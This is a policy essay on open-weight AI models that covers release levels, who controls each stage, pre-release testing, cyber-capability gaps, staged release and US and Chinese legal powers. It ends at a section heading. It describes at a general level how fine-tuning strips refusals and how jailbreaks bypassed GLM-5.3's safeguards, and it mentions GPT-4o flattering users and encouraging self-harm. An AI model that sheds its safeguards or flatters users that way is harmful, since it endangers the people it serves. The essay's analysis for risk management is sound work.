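# Open-Weight AI Models: Who May Inspect, Run, Change, Share and Connect Them, and Who Answers for Misuse

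## The seven things people do with a released model

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic and Google keep the weights of Claude and Gemini private, and people use those models over the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones. It says that they spread power and are easier for safety researchers to study, but that their risks are hard to manage because anyone with a copy can switch off the filters around the model and alter the model itself.

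Public debate about these models is mostly about whether to publish them, but once a model is published, many other people decide what to do with it. A hospital testing a model on old case notes and a fraudster removing its safeguards both start from the same download, so a rule about "open models" that ignores what they do with it will be wrong for at least one of them.

### What a download contains

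A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights start out random. In training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this a great many times.

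Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a much smaller set of examples, and it can be cheap. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. A grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights holds 64 million numbers. The correction is the product of two smaller grids, 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, which together hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. People can share the correction as a small separate file.

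The full weights are larger. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the model with the longest inputs it accepts takes twelve Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or about $300,000 before the cost of servers. Small models need far less hardware. For example, DeepSeek has published an 8-billion-weight model, trained to imitate R1, that runs on a personal computer.

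Someone who uses a model over a company's interface never handles such a file. The prompt goes to the company's computers, where software usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that users often cannot see) and may check the text against filters. The model then computes an answer, which more filters may check before it goes back to the user. The company can log the whole exchange, refuse a request, close an account or replace the model overnight. The weights alone come with none of these controls. They do retain whatever caution the developer trained into the model, though further training can remove it.

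Many people also use open-weight models through an interface, because other companies run Llama for paying customers. Those customers depend on the company running the model much as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI. A model is called "open-weight" because its developer released the weights, so the term gives little information about how a given user accesses it.

Nor does it mean "open source", although companies like to use the two terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. That definition, as quoted in *Unbundling AI Openness*, a draft article by Alan Rozenshtein, Chinmayi Sharma and Parth Nobel, requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it and share it. Llama's licence doesn't meet this definition because companies with more than 700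 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and a list of prohibited uses binds everyone else. DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence but kept the training data and training code private, so people can alter the model freely but can't rebuild it or check what it learned from.

R1 is typical in this. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma 2026, published version) surveys ten leading models. Six had public weights, and the developers of five of them had released neither training data nor training code. The exception was Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, whose training data were only partly open.

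### The acts and the parties

People do seven things with a model that are worth keeping apart.

- Inspecting means looking inside, at the weights and at the intermediate numbers the model computes as it works. A doctoral student records which of those numbers change when a true sentence becomes a false one.
- Evaluating means setting tasks and scoring the results. A hospital has the model summarise two hundred old case notes and asks its doctors to mark them.
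- Running means using the model to produce output. A translator runs a small one on a laptop so that a client's contracts never leave the room.
- Modifying means changing the weights, usually by fine-tuning. A health-technology firm trains the model further on its own medical records.
- Redistributing means passing on copies, altered or not. A hobbyist compresses a model to fit an ordinary graphics card and uploads the result.
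- Removing safeguards means disabling the measures meant to stop harmful use. A crime novelist, tired of refusals, trains the model until it stops refusing.
- Connecting to tools means letting the model's output set off actions in other software. A newspaper lets it delete duplicate articles from its website.

These seven activities overlap. Evaluating a model nearly always involves running it, and removing safeguards is often a kind of modifying. Removing safeguards has its own entry because few people would want the same rule for teaching a model Welsh and teaching it never to refuse, even though the two are technically the same operation. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, so the boundary between modifying a model and removing its safeguards is less clear than the list suggests.

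The developer trained the original model and decided to release it. An independent evaluator, such as a university group or a state institute, tests it from outside. A host stores the weights for download, as the repository Hugging Face does, or runs the model for customers. Running the model gives a host far more control than storing the weights. A modifier changes the weights, producing a derivative. A deployer builds the model into a product and decides which data and tools it can reach. A user gives the running model its instructions. The state makes the rules and may also evaluate or deploy models itself.

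One person can fill several roles, as the novelist does by modifying, deploying and using a model in one evening. A single product can also involve a developer in one country, two successive modifiers in other countries, and a deployer who has never heard of either modifier.

### One file, every ability

A company that offers a model through an interface can allow some of the seven acts and withhold others. It can sell answers without fine-tuning, sell fine-tuning without releasing the weights, or let one auditor inspect the internal numbers under contract. Publishing the weights allows all seven at once, limited only by the user's hardware and skill. The same file lets a student study how a model refuses requests and lets someone else train the refusals out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty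 of managing open-weight models to the fact that people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

The developer can still attach a licence, which governs permission (what a party is allowed to do) but has almost no effect on ability (what the party can do in practice). For each act, we can ask whether an ordinary outsider had the permission and the ability to do it with Llama 3.1 405B and with GPT-4, two of the models that Solaiman and colleagues compared in early 2025.

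| Act | Llama 3.1 405B, downloaded: permission | Llama 3.1 405B: ability | GPT-4, hosted: permission | GPT-4: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluate | Yes | Yes, in private | Yes, within the terms of use | Through prompts, while the account stays open |
| Run | Yes, except for prohibited uses; the largest firms need a separate licence | Yes, for any use, given the hardware | Yes, within the terms | Only on the provider's computers |
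| Modify | Yes, except for prohibited uses | Yes; full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes of memory | Through a fine-tuning service | The same; the customer never holds the new weights |
| Redistribute | Yes, on Meta's terms | Yes, on any terms | No | No, there is no file to pass on |
| Remove safeguards | Prohibited uses stay prohibited | Yes | No | Sometimes; the provider can respond |
| Connect to tools | Yes, except for prohibited uses | Yes | Yes, within the terms | Yes, until the provider cuts access |

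For GPT-4, the permission and ability columns mostly agree, because OpenAI enforces its terms by withholding what people would need to break them. Safeguards are the exception, since clever prompts and fine-tuning services sometimes get around them. For Llama, all the conditions are in the permission column, and every entry in the ability column is "yes".

The gap has mattered in at least one alleged case. Meta's terms prohibit military use, but reports of military applications appeared anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from this that legal protections offer little practical security once the weights are public. That is probably too sweeping. A licence can only threaten legal action after a breach, but that threat means something to a company with a legal department and assets to lose, and much less to someone anonymous.

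A party's duties, meaning what it must do, can also differ from what it is able to do. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on developers after release. Developers can't patch copies they don't hold, so, as Nobel and colleagues point out, no developer of a published frontier model could have met those obligations.

No one can recall a model once its weights are released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which can't be rolled back this way. Hosts can take a model down, which makes it harder to find, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

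### Finer distinctions than "open or closed"

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access rather than just open and closed: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API (which lets other programs query the model), downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and all other components. More open levels let outsiders audit more but leave the developer with less control.

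Staged release is more a path along this gradient than a point on it. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and researched possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first, but somebody leaked the weights twelve days later. The steps along the gradient are also very unequal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks a boundary where open-weight release begins and treats everything past it as irreversible, whereas a developer can retreat from any earlier level.

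The gradient distinguishes releases by how much a developer gives out, so it covers only the developer's choices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about the gradient and related proposals, which all concern "decisions a developer makes about its own interface". After a download there is no interface, and the people making decisions are mostly not the developer. Solaiman acknowledged this gap, saying it was unclear who or what should be held responsible when a system harms someone.

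The 2025 paper by Solaiman and colleagues separates "available" from "accessible". It breaks access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills, licence terms) and utility (what the model is good for, such as the languages it handles). Llama 3.1 405B was available to nearly anyone. By download it was accessible to people with $300,000 of processors, and through other companies' services to anyone who could pay about $5 per million tokens of input. So a host that adds a simple chat window to a model changes who can misuse it without changing its weights. This is useful for assigning responsibility, but the paper doesn't assign any. It notes that a company running an API can block a user and that nobody can monitor a local copy, but leaves open whether the company has to block anyone.

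Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer, and human labour. Each can be more or less open independently of the others; Anthropic, for instance, publishes Claude's system prompts but not its weights. The draft called the resulting grid the "AI openness matrix". It is more useful for assigning responsibility than the other two schemes, because components have owners, and the article names them, from chip designers to the firms that build applications. But the matrix describes who controls a component and how open they have made it. By the time harm happens, the weights involved are a copy on somebody's server, perhaps after two rounds of fine-tuning by strangers, and the developer has no control over that copy. The article proposes a research agenda on liability but does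 not say who should be liable.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, make a less well-known proposal that looks more like a list of acts and parties. They classify access by the part of the model, the "access style" (sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and the group of people. They distrust the single spectrum because it suggests that what people can do with a model increases with its openness. However, they ask which groups should get which kind of access, whereas publishing the weights gives every group the same access.

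None of these schemes has a rule that ties a choice to the party who made it. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposed one during the July 2026 dispute over restricting open weights, in an essay titled *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Under his rule, developers would answer for training, testing and release; repositories for checking files and for what they display about a model's origin; product builders for data access, tools and human approval; and users for deliberate misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes a similar position on company practice, arguing that a developer's controls "do not travel with the weights", so those who adapt, host and deploy the model need their own.

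A developer who publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control over them. If responsibility depended only on the control that remained, developers could easily escape it by publishing. Buytaert, a declared supporter of open weights, addresses this by counting the release itself as a choice the developer controlled. That seems right, and it means responsibility depends heavily on what the developer knew and had tested before the release.

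## Testing before release and the power to block it

A developer can't correct a model once it is published, so it has to learn what it can about the model's dangers before release. That means deciding what to test and what to compare the results with. Someone also has to see the results and have the authority to block the release, and with open-weight models that has usually been the developer.

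### What a capable modifier could get

Developers often check a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. This works reasonably well for a hosted model, since the company decides which version its customers use. With an open-weight model, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected to this kind of testing for that reason in the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. One of their results shows how badly it can mislead. On a biology test that asks for long written answers, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts.

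Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, made this a general rule in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced party could extract from it through fine-tuning. Few users have that expertise, but a single professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for people with none of those skills to download.

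Testers have to decide how capable they should assume this modifier is. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That seems about right, because the release makes the most difference to this attacker. Someone with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch and wouldn't need the release.

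OpenAI published the study in August 2025, alongside gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats.

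The researchers made versions of gpt-oss-120b that were as capable in biology and in hacking as they could make them, and kept them private. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. They used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted version.

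The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. In hacking, the modified model did worse than o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

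The scores are out of date because the open-weight models of 2026 are much stronger, but the test design is still good. It has two weaknesses. The researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also measured only what OpenAI could extract with the methods of August 2025, which may understate what others could do with the weights once they have better methods, better data or better tools to connect them to. If OpenAI retested the model in two years and found new dangers, it couldn't withdraw the weights people had already downloaded.

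Thinking Machines, an American AI company, followed a similar plan for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations that had early access, and a fine-tuning study. In that study, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This test looks weaker than OpenAI's because removing refusals reveals what a model already knows, while OpenAI also trained its model to get better at the dangerous tasks, as a determined attacker might.

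### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question and Thinking Machines' conclusion both concern marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Considering marginal risk is sensible because almost any capable model can help somebody do something bad, and would look too dangerous to publish if judged on that alone. If a fraudster can already download three models that write convincing scam letters, withholding a fourth protects nobody and deprives everyone else of it.

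How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline, which should be what a malicious person can already get hold of, at what price and with how much trouble. Testers usually compare capability instead, and they often switch off the closed models' safeguards, which an attacker may be unable to do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so it would help if others repeated the comparison. If it holds up, publishing a model that is merely as good as a closed one can still add a lot of risk, because the closed one was never really available to attackers.

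Thinking Machines partly did this. It considered whether harmful capabilities would be easier to use in Inkling because the model was easy to customise or could handle images and sound, even if other models already had those capabilities.

A harder problem is that small increases add up. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores at most three points higher on a test of hacking skill than the best model available. If the best model now scores 30, ten more releases could raise the top score to 60 without any developer breaking the rule. Each release, including those by competitors, becomes part of the baseline for the next, so nobody has to justify the whole rise.

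Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, although the steps were larger. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, into working attacks. GLM-5.2, published in June, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3, published in July by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August and scored 54 per cent, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot's release made GLM-5.3's gain look smaller, because GLM-5.3 scored 22 points more than Kimi K3 but 30 points more than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model eight weeks earlier.

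Concordia AI and Z.ai recognise the problem in their framework, and they recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. But they also recommend basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier, with the most testing for models that exceed it and only simplified evaluation for those well below it. This is risky when the frontier is moving quickly, because a model well below the frontier of December 2026 can still be better at hacking than anything that existed in 2025.

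The obvious remedy is to add an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold. An absolute limit catches the gradual increase that marginal comparisons miss, while marginal comparisons prevent a government from banning what everyone already has. Some models will cross the absolute limit but add little because an earlier release crossed it too. Blocking them would be hard to justify, since most of the damage would already be done.

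### How far open-weight models trail

Defenders can use the gap between open and closed models to estimate how long they have before anyone can download what only a few companies now control. The gap also limits how long blocking a release would delay that access.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI tests an open-weight model, finds closed models that performed about as well on the same tests, and counts the months between the release dates.

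AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking software apart to see how it works. The tasks ranged from ones for technically minded beginners to ones that need ten years' experience, and each model got five attempts at each. The second was the cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts.

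The short tasks gave the smaller gaps, and AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap was probably a little smaller than it measured. The ranges had no defenders watching for intruders, which makes them easier to break into than a well-protected company.

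Later measurements broadly agree. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several hacking tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) added results from three new and better-protected ranges.

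| Test and date | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Cyber ranges, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Combined index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
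| New cyber ranges, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |

So the gap has held fairly steady since mid-2026, while the models anyone can download have become much more capable. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5, and that each success cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest range, which two newer OpenAI models had completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

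These figures all concern hacking. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag in biology may be different.

### Opening access in stages

If a developer can't be sure what people will do with a model, it can let a few of them try it first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Subscribers could use the hosted model straight away, but only selected security partners got its more sensitive hacking features. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models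 in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, but hadn't planned for how much better it would become at exploiting them. A developer that trains a model to find flaws should probably expect it to get somewhat better at exploiting them too, and should test for this before announcing a release date for the weights.

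During the two-week delay, the security partners could use the model to find and report software flaws. This is useful, but repairing software and getting the repairs to users often takes longer than two weeks. Z.ai could also improve the model's refusals, though Fasano and colleagues' tests suggest that attackers could get past them without retraining the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The strongest case for the delay is that it gave the company time to change its mind, though there is no sign that it came close to doing so.

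Outside experts with no stake in the release had little chance to influence it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about a month after the announcement, and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI finished its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, three weeks after anyone could download the weights.

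Testing went better with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes tested it in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, found that the model was well behind the best closed ones. In ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes could run only a small set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and since Moonshot is in Beijing, they couldn't have made it delay publication if the results had been worse. Still, the episode shows that a government can test an open-weight model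 before publication if the developer offers a hosted version first, even for only eleven days.

Thinking Machines proposes a longer path, in which a limited group gets access to the hosted model first, then the public does, under monitoring, and the weights may follow. Between hosted access and open weights there is a stage of hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the developer keeps the weights and can watch for abuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour this stage. The longer path gives security teams time to repair systems and build defences, and lets vetted researchers look inside the model. The developer also learns from the monitored stage what misuse to expect once the controls are gone.

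The company says that these stages need not end in open weights. But it admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, what should cause a pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. These questions are important because without a condition for stopping, staging only delays the release. A useful policy would name the test results that would halt the process and require the developer to publish these criteria before running the tests, when it doesn't yet know whether the results will favor release.

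### The dispute of July 2026

A public argument over whether to slow or stop these releases began in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. They argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, increase competition and give customers more control. They also said openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to AI's capabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

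Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that stopping law-abiding American businesses from using a model does nothing to stop criminals from using it. He wanted mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend). The industry proposals he praised would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also said that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

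Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim about defenders. He thought attackers were at least as likely to gain more, and gave biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Axios reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails prevented American models from helping. This is a good example of what the letter's signatories had in mind, because the open-weight model met a defender's urgent and legitimate need that a closed provider's filters couldn't distinguish from an attacker's. Z.ai has also published a list of more than 2,400 security flaws that its models found in open-source software.

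When the makers of Firefox fix a security flaw, the fix can appear in the browser's public code before users receive the update. Anyone who reads the fix carefully can work out what the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could therefore exploit a flaw that the makers had already fixed, before the update reached users.

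Neither the letter's claim nor its opposite is true everywhere, because it matters how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. A company that can update its users' software overnight may gain from a model that finds flaws, while a hospital that runs ten-year-old equipment probably won't. Amodei's worry seems stronger for biology, because people's immunity can't be updated as quickly as software.

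Dries Buytaert sided with the letter in *Responsibility follows control*, but he accepted that a government might sometimes have to block a release. He would allow this only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools already available, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move access to another country or channel. By catastrophic he meant mass casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes ordinary fraud. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that line, though he thought one eventually would.

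Buytaert's first condition is a marginal-risk test, and like all such tests it could allow a series of releases that each make catastrophe only a little easier, even if the increases add up. The second is hard to apply because it is unclear how long a reduction in danger must last to be meaningful. If an American developer is about to publish the strongest open-weight model in the world, and Chinese developers will match it in five months, blocking it reduces the danger for five months. AISI treats a gap of that length as valuable preparation time for defenders. The delay would be less useful if nobody used it to prepare, or if the same block applied to every later model until American developers gave up on open weights.

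Before publication, the developer has the weights and the government doesn't, so a government could meet Buytaert's standard of clear evidence only if the developer had to test its model and show someone the results. That is close to what Amodei asked for, and the two positions fit together better than the July argument suggested. A government would learn what it is dealing with from mandatory testing, then use Buytaert's conditions to decide whether it may act. Amodei's July statement had no such conditions, since he didn't say what should happen to a model that does badly.

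### Whether a government can stop publication

The United States already controls exports of some software and technology, but its rules don't fit open weights well. The Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover published material, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A company might therefore need a licence to send a controlled file to one foreign customer but not to post it publicly online.

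In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations but exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

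Export controls have since returned in another form. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Anthropic could comply because it runs the model and can close accounts. But a developer can't limit publicly posted weights to Americans, so the government could control their export only by forbidding publication.

The US government has required permission to publish software before. In the 1990s it treated posting strong encryption software on the internet as an export that needed a licence, and people who had written such software sued, saying that the rules violated their freedom of speech. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed with one of them, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, in 1999. But the court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed the rules before a final ruling. In *Junger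 v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that code is speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Weights are a harder First Amendment case than source code. No person writes them, and no one can read 405 billion numbers and learn an idea from them the way a programmer learns from a page of code. People mostly want weights so they can run them. But many researchers share their results by publishing weights, and other researchers study the numbers to find out how models work. A court might avoid the question, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied and upheld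 the challenged law.

If a court treated a ban on publishing weights as a rule about what the file does, the government would have to show that the ban served an important interest and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Evidence that the same capabilities were already available, or would soon be available from abroad, would count against the ban, so a developer's lawyer would in effect argue Buytaert's two conditions.

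American courts would be more suspicious of a requirement to get permission before publishing, because they are especially hostile to censorship in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court said that the censor must carry the burden of proof, any delay before a judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly. Companies could also object to a duty to test and report, as compelled speech, but it is probably much safer legally than a duty to wait for approval.

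In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill with a procedure of this kind, which Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The court requirement would help the bill survive a free-speech challenge, but the "imminent" standard is hard to apply to open weights. A published model may become dangerous a year after release, when someone has worked out how to modify it, and a court order can't recall the file by then.

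In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further, proposing that the government be able to block risky training as well as require outside testing. Blocking training would have an advantage for open weights, because a model that was never trained can't be published or stolen. But officials would have to judge a model's dangers before anyone could test it. Both plans were still proposals in early December 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November one as a way for big companies to capture their regulators.

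No American law would settle the matter alone, because the open-weight models that lead on hacking tests come from China. The Chinese government has proposed its own export controls in a draft of 16 October 2026, which covers 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption clearly protects models like GLM-5.3, whose weights are already out. It wouldn't cover a model that hasn't been published, so a first release might still need a licence, even if an easy one. That would give Beijing a power to block releases that Washington doesn't clearly have. The list isn't final. Until it takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies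 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

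## Who may inspect and evaluate a model

A government deciding whether to block a model and a hospital deciding whether to use one need evidence from someone other than the developer. An outsider can get it by inspecting the model and the developer's records, or by evaluating the model and publishing the results. Someone allowed to do one may not be allowed to do the other. Anyone with a paid account can evaluate a closed model without seeing inside it, while an auditor who has read a developer's internal records may have agreed not to publish what they contain.

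### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the answers and lets the tester fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives the tester all the model's internal numbers and lets them redesign the fine-tuning process.

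Black-box tests can reveal dangerous behaviour in a model but are bad at ruling it out. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who asks 1,000 times still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing them. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The tester can then multiply these probabilities along a dangerous answer to find the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear, though the model could word the same instructions in many other ways. White-box access also allows attacks on the model's internal numbers, which sometimes bring out abilities that prompts don't.

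Testers also need information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can mostly just run the tests they already have.

| What the tester has | A claim it can support | A claim it can't settle |
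|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | "The model gave dangerous help in these cases" | "The model can't give dangerous help" |
| Some internal numbers and a fine-tuning service | "This rare answer has a probability of one in a million" | "No modification would make the model dangerous" |
| Full weights | "Our best attempt at malicious training produced this much capability" | "The developer removed dangerous papers from the training data" |
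| Full weights, training data and internal records | "The developer tested the version it released" | "The developer hid nothing from us" |

Companies usually resist giving outside testers deep access because a tester might leak the weights or work out trade secrets. The risk of a leak is a weak objection when the developer is about to publish the weights. Outside testers of a future open-weight model should therefore get full access to the weights before release, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends, so that attackers don't soon have better access than the testers did.

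### What published weights still hide

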